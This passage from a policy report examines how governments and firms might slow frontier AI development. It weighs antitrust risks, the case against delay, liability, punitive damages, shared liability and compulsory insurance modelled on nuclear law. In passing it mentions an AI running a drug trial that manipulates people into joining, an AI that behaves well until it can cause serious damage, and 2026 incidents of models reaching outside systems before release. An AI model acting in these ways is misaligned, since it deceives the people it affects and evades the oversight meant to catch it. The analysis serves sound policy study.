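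The two-firm model suggests that restraint is hard to combine with export controls. In its pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the two slow down together only after that. The US proposals would ask China to slow down while it was still behind. China might agree if it thought the danger was great enough, but it would have less to gain than a rival that had caught up. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a modest start.

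### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking the law. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. The subscribers want to represent paying customers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the company leaders' public support for the essay was part of an agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

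The plaintiffs object to companies adopting "collective restraint" in place of what each would do under competition. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. US law makes broadly the same distinction. It forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, but a company may set its own pace after watching what a rival does. Courts can still infer an agreement from public statements and matching behaviour, so chief executives who endorse each other's plans take some legal risk.

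In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace themselves without a contract because each acts in its own interest, given how it expects the other to respond. Companies could lawfully attempt something similar by announcing their own limits and letting independent evaluators publish whether they keep to them. Private talks about release dates or shared caps on research would carry much more legal risk. Legislation that set a common pace would avoid most of that risk, since the companies would be obeying a law.

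In the September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had tried earlier that year to include a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff were associated with that attempt. Another Republican senator, Josh Hawley, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition.

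Writers on antitrust agree more about the risk than about the remedy. An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty, whether justified or not, discourages cooperation on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. It quotes a leading AI company as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Coordinated Pausing* presents pausing together as promising but also names antitrust law as an obstacle. Guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss would be a smaller step than an antitrust exemption, but it would not stop customers from suing.

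A good waiver would be narrow, covering only the safety risks that justify it. It could let companies exchange test results and warn each other of dangers, while still forbidding them to discuss prices, customers or products unrelated to those risks. An agreement on overall speed is harder to limit this way, because the speed of improvement is one of the main things AI companies compete on.

### The case against slowing down

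Critics of a slowdown start with the harm it would do. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and has described losing a parent to a disease that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is right, any delay will mean more deaths. For example, if AI medicine would save a million lives a year from the day it arrived, a six-month delay would result in 500,000 preventable deaths.

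According to Fudenberg and Koh, several writers, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, have argued that a rival will press ahead if one side slows down. On this view, the delay would hurt the United States, and the world would still get the same dangerous systems from a less careful developer. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, saying that strong rules could bankrupt the companies asking for them.

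One objection, mentioned earlier, is that a slowdown could preserve the leaders' position. It could also raise their profits. Training runs cost billions, so companies that all agreed to do fewer would save money without losing their places. The model can't settle this, because its firms pay nothing to develop AI and so would never slow down just to cut costs. The lawsuit's lead attorney also argues that private agreements between powerful companies would make AI more dangerous, since competition holds each company accountable for its own safety.

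Much of this case depends on how bad a failure could be. If a six-month delay led to 500,000 deaths, it would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people by 0.05 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million, the required reduction is 5 percentage points. A delay that only postponed the same risk would not lower the chance at all. The suspicion about profits is a good reason to prefer a public law to a private agreement, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. The argument about rivals is strongest against a long slowdown by one country, and weaker against a short one that uses up only part of that country's lead.

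The hardest question critics ask supporters of a slowdown is what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A critic can answer that researchers will learn even more from next year's models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same speed no matter how fast AI develops. If slower development also slowed safety research, so that *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the cutoffs would rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and the firms would race at a hazard of 0.7.

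## Liability and insurance

A company that has to pay for the harm its systems cause has a reason to invest in safety before any accident, whatever its rivals do. Liability falls on the company responsible, whereas a crackdown burdens careful and careless companies alike. Liability therefore appeals to governments that would rather not regulate. Its main weakness is that the worst AI disasters could cost far more than any company owns.

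### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. If the developer has to pay for all of it, the risk costs the developer $10 million on average, the same as it costs society. The developer will then take any precaution that removes the risk for less than $10 million, and the government doesn't have to know which precaution that is.

Current law often lets AI developers avoid paying for the harm their systems cause. Under negligence, the usual rule in the United States, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that reasonable care would have prevented the injury. The law professor Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that had done all the standard tests would probably escape liability if a criminal got around its safeguards and used its system to run a huge scam, even if its engineers had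 known the safeguards were weak. Weil would instead apply strict liability, which already covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under that rule, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Careful firms still pay less over time, because they cause fewer accidents.

But US courts don't always accept common practice as a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found fault, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. In the earlier assurance game, courts compared each firm only with its rival, so neither paid damages when both were careless. If courts followed the tugboat ruling and also made each firm pay more than 2 when both were careless, each would do better by being careful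 whatever its rival did.

### When the damage exceeds what a firm owns

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected cost to society is $500 million. But if the developer can lose at most $400 billion, its own expected cost is only $40 million. The developer would reject a $100 million precaution that removed the risk entirely, even though the precaution would have a net benefit to society of $400 million.

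The developer also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. A precaution that reduced the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save society $400 million on average but save the developer nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay for all the harm it causes "judgment-proof".

The problem shrinks as AI companies grow richer. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion in 2025, but the Associated Press (2026) reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading that November. In the example, a developer with that much to lose would face an expected cost of $175 million, which is still only about a third of the cost to society. Victims could not collect the full $1.75 trillion because much of it would vanish after a catastrophe, but shareholders would still lose that value.

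### Charging for harm or approving releases

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares two charges a government could impose on a developer. The first equals the harm that actually occurs, so it works like strict liability. The second equals the harm the regulator expects, and the developer pays it in advance.

In the model, a developer can release a system to everyone at once or try it on a limited number of users first. The harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but each additional user adds less information than the last.

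Suppose a full release would bring in $1 billion, equal to its benefit to users, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it would cause $15 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1.5 billion, so the developer shouldn't release the system on current evidence. The table shows what the developer would do under each charge.

| | Charge for realised harm | Charge for expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer agrees about the risk and can pay in full | Expects to pay $1.5 billion, so doesn't release | Pays $1.5 billion, so doesn't release |
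| Developer thinks the chance of harm is 4% | Expects to pay $0.6 billion, so releases | Pays $1.5 billion, so doesn't release |
| Developer can't pay more than its revenue | Expects to pay $0.1 billion, so releases | Pays $1 billion, so gains nothing by releasing |

The charge for expected harm prevents the full release in all three cases, but the trial can still be too large. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it wants more trial users than the regulator would choose. The regulator could correct for this with a further charge if it knew how optimistic the developer was. But it can't observe the developer's beliefs, and the developer could reduce the further charge by pretending to be pessimistic.

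Limited liability also makes trials too large. Suppose each trial user brings in $10 and causes $15 of expected harm. Society loses $5 per user, which may be worth it for the information gained. The developer pays at most the $10 of revenue, so it loses nothing and keeps adding users as long as it might learn something from them.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour direct control. The regulator limits the size of the trial, examines the results, and approves or forbids wider release. It doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because even the most optimistic developer can't exceed the limit. If the initial risk is low enough, the regulator allows full release immediately. If a release can't be undone, a trial is useless and the regulator has to decide at the start. This system gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety, because a developer whose trial goes well can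 sell to everyone.

Developers sometimes run such trials voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before wider release.

The case for trials is weaker for catastrophic risks. Harm may not grow in proportion to the number of users, since one trial user could be enough to start an epidemic. In the incidents of 2026, AI models reached outside systems before any release. Guerreiro and colleagues' model also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If one developer's accident made the regulator too pessimistic, the regulator could withhold approval from every developer, which would amount to a crackdown. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging developers for harm that occurs works well where developers know much more about the risks than regulators and the two largely agree.

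### Three ways to make developers count larger losses

Other proposals keep liability but try to make developers take account of losses they couldn't pay for.

| Remedy | Who monitors whom | Whether careful firms pay less |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | Courts examine a developer after a victim sues | Yes, if care prevents near misses |
| Shared residual liability | Developers monitor their rivals | Only if each firm's share reflects its care |
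| Compulsory insurance | An insurer monitors developers | Only if the insurer can tell which firms are careful |

#### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those people, and punitive damages would make the developer also pay for having released a system that might have deceived people with far worse results.

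This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. In the $5 trillion example, if they are 1,000 times as common, the developer has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss. Punitive damages of $5 billion per near miss would then cost it $500 million on average, which restores the full incentive. If near misses were only ten times as common, the damages for each would have to be $500 billion, more than the developer owns. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests that governments may need to approve systems in advance if warnings turn out to be rare. An AI system that behaved well until it could do serious damage would give no warning.

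Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, so a $10 million injury could hardly support a $5 billion award without a change in the law. Awards that large would also discourage companies from being open about incidents. If courts had treated the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 as near misses, other companies would have had a strong reason not to look for their own.

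#### Shared residual liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other leading developers should pay the rest. Friedman bases the proposal on the US system in which insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor.

Suppose five developers each have $400 billion to lose, and one of them creates the 1 in 10,000 risk of $5 trillion in damage. Together the five could pay $2 trillion, so the risk now costs the industry $200 million on average instead of $40 million, and the $100 million precaution is worthwhile for the group. But the developer that creates the risk still expects to lose only $40 million, so its rivals would have to press it to take the precaution or help pay for it. Friedman expects the developers to agree on audits and share safety tools, and would exempt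 such agreements from antitrust law.

Sharing the cost could make a developer less careful if it expected its rivals to pay for its mistakes, a problem called moral hazard. Friedman's simplest answer is for rivals to pay only after the responsible firm has exhausted its own funds. It might make sense for them to pay sooner if the firm's collapse would hand its technology to someone more reckless, and in that case the firm could repay them over time.

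In Friedman's plan, a riskier firm owes a larger share, but the suggested measures of risk are computing power, model size and AI revenue. These measure scale more than care, so a large careful developer could owe more than a small careless one. A smaller share also stops protecting a careful firm when the damage is large enough. If its share were 10%, it would owe $10 billion of a $100 billion shortfall, but $460 billion of the $4.6 trillion shortfall in the example. The second amount would ruin both the careful firm and its least careful rival, much as an indiscriminate crackdown would.

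#### Compulsory insurance

An insurer has a reason to inspect a developer because it pays for the developer's failures. Trout would require a few leading developers each to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, bought from an outside insurer with a strong financial rating. Trout would bar captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, because they would have little reason to challenge the parent's decisions.

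Trout thinks a broader requirement with coverage limits of about $100 million would achieve much less. The largest companies would insure themselves, and other insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could. These insurers would also compete for customers and wait to learn about the risks from claims. That approach is reasonable for errors such as a chatbot giving a wrong refund, but not for disasters.

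Insurance can't cover much of a $5 trillion loss. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could offer one company at most about $20 billion of cover. If the chance of such a loss is 1 in 10,000, the expected payout on that policy is $2 million, and a premium of that size would barely affect a developer's decisions. Actual premiums would be much higher. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10% of the limit on a policy of a few hundred million dollars, or $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover. But most of that premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty, so careful and careless developers might pay nearly the same.

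An insurer would therefore have to improve safety mainly by inspecting developers and refusing to cover those that didn't meet its conditions. Insurance could also correct for developers' optimism. The developer most eager to build a powerful system may be the one that most underestimates the danger, but its yearly premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk. The premium resembles the charge for expected harm in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, except that it reflects harm only up to the policy's limit.

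### What nuclear insurance achieved

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what US nuclear operators must pay after an accident. According to Kierans and colleagues, the cap equals the most insurance available to the industry. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar arrangement for AI, with compulsory insurance, a cap, and strict liability that falls only on the developer.

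Nuclear insurers monitor their customers. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds, so careful operators pay less.

But this cover was already in place before the Three Mile Island accident. Trout replies that there might have been more accidents without it, which nobody can test. An insurer that covers many plants is well placed to spread the lesson of a near miss, yet the operators at Three Mile Island never clearly learned of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. This record shows at most that insurers can inspect and reward care, not that they can reliably prevent a serious accident.

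The Price-Anderson Act is also a precedent for shared liability. Since amendments in 1975, it has required every operator to contribute, originally up to $5 million per reactor, if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible operator's insurance. The operators set up their system of mutual inspections only after Three Mile Island. A small shared liability was evidently not enough to make them police each other, though a much larger one might be.

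Weil and Trout disagree about whether AI liability needs a cap. Weil argues that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, especially since regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but not yet advanced AI. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a firm pays, so a legal cap set well above its assets gives up little and makes the risk insurable. Trout doubts that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it only to reduce how much development they do.

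The growth of AI companies has weakened Trout's argument. For the developer with $400 billion to lose, a $200 billion cap would cut the expected cost of the catastrophe from $40 million to $20 million. And if the most dangerous development is already going too fast, it could be good for companies to do less of it.

### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Insurance can reduce harm, but it can also increase it, because an insured firm has less to lose. The studies Trout reviews suggest that insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, reduced accidents, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful. Trout identifies several conditions that help insurers reduce risk, and leading AI developers meet only some of them.

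| Condition | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|
| A few large customers, so that close inspection is worth its cost | Met |
| Potential losses too large for the insurer to wait and learn from claims | Not met, because policies largely exclude catastrophes |
| A specialised insurer, preferably one that its customers own | Not met for catastrophes |
| Clear and strict liability | Not met |
| Risks that insurers have identified and can model | Partly met |

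Clear liability matters because an insurer can save money by helping its customers avoid blame instead of preventing harm. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information after a breach. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer low safety standards, because courts compare each firm's precautions with those of other firms. Strict liability removes both incentives, since an insurer can then save money only by preventing harm.

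Insurers have handled known dangers fairly well, even rare ones. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped reasonably well with COVID-19, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had overlooked the risk and suffered heavy losses. Insurers could learn about known AI dangers, such as attacks on power grids, but the technology changes so quickly that a model of the risk may be unreliable a year later.

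AI insurance so far covers mostly ordinary failures. Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups, including Trout's employer, had begun to offer AI cover by 2025. Meanwhile, insurers were adding AI exclusions to general policies, a trend that Guerreiro and colleagues also noted in May 2026. Existing policies almost always exclude damage from war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the catastrophes that most worry AI experts.

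Legislation has done little to fill the gap. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. The California and New York laws on advanced AI rely on fines and don't require developers to carry insurance.

A law that required insurance would create a new danger, because no developer could operate without it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the US government intervened. If insurers withdrew in the same way after one AI company's disaster, careful developers would have to stop along with careless ones. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would make insurance companies provide cover jointly if the developers failed to form one. A mutual would be less likely to withdraw, because its owners would need the cover to stay in business. It could raise the careless firm's premium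 instead of ending cover for every developer.
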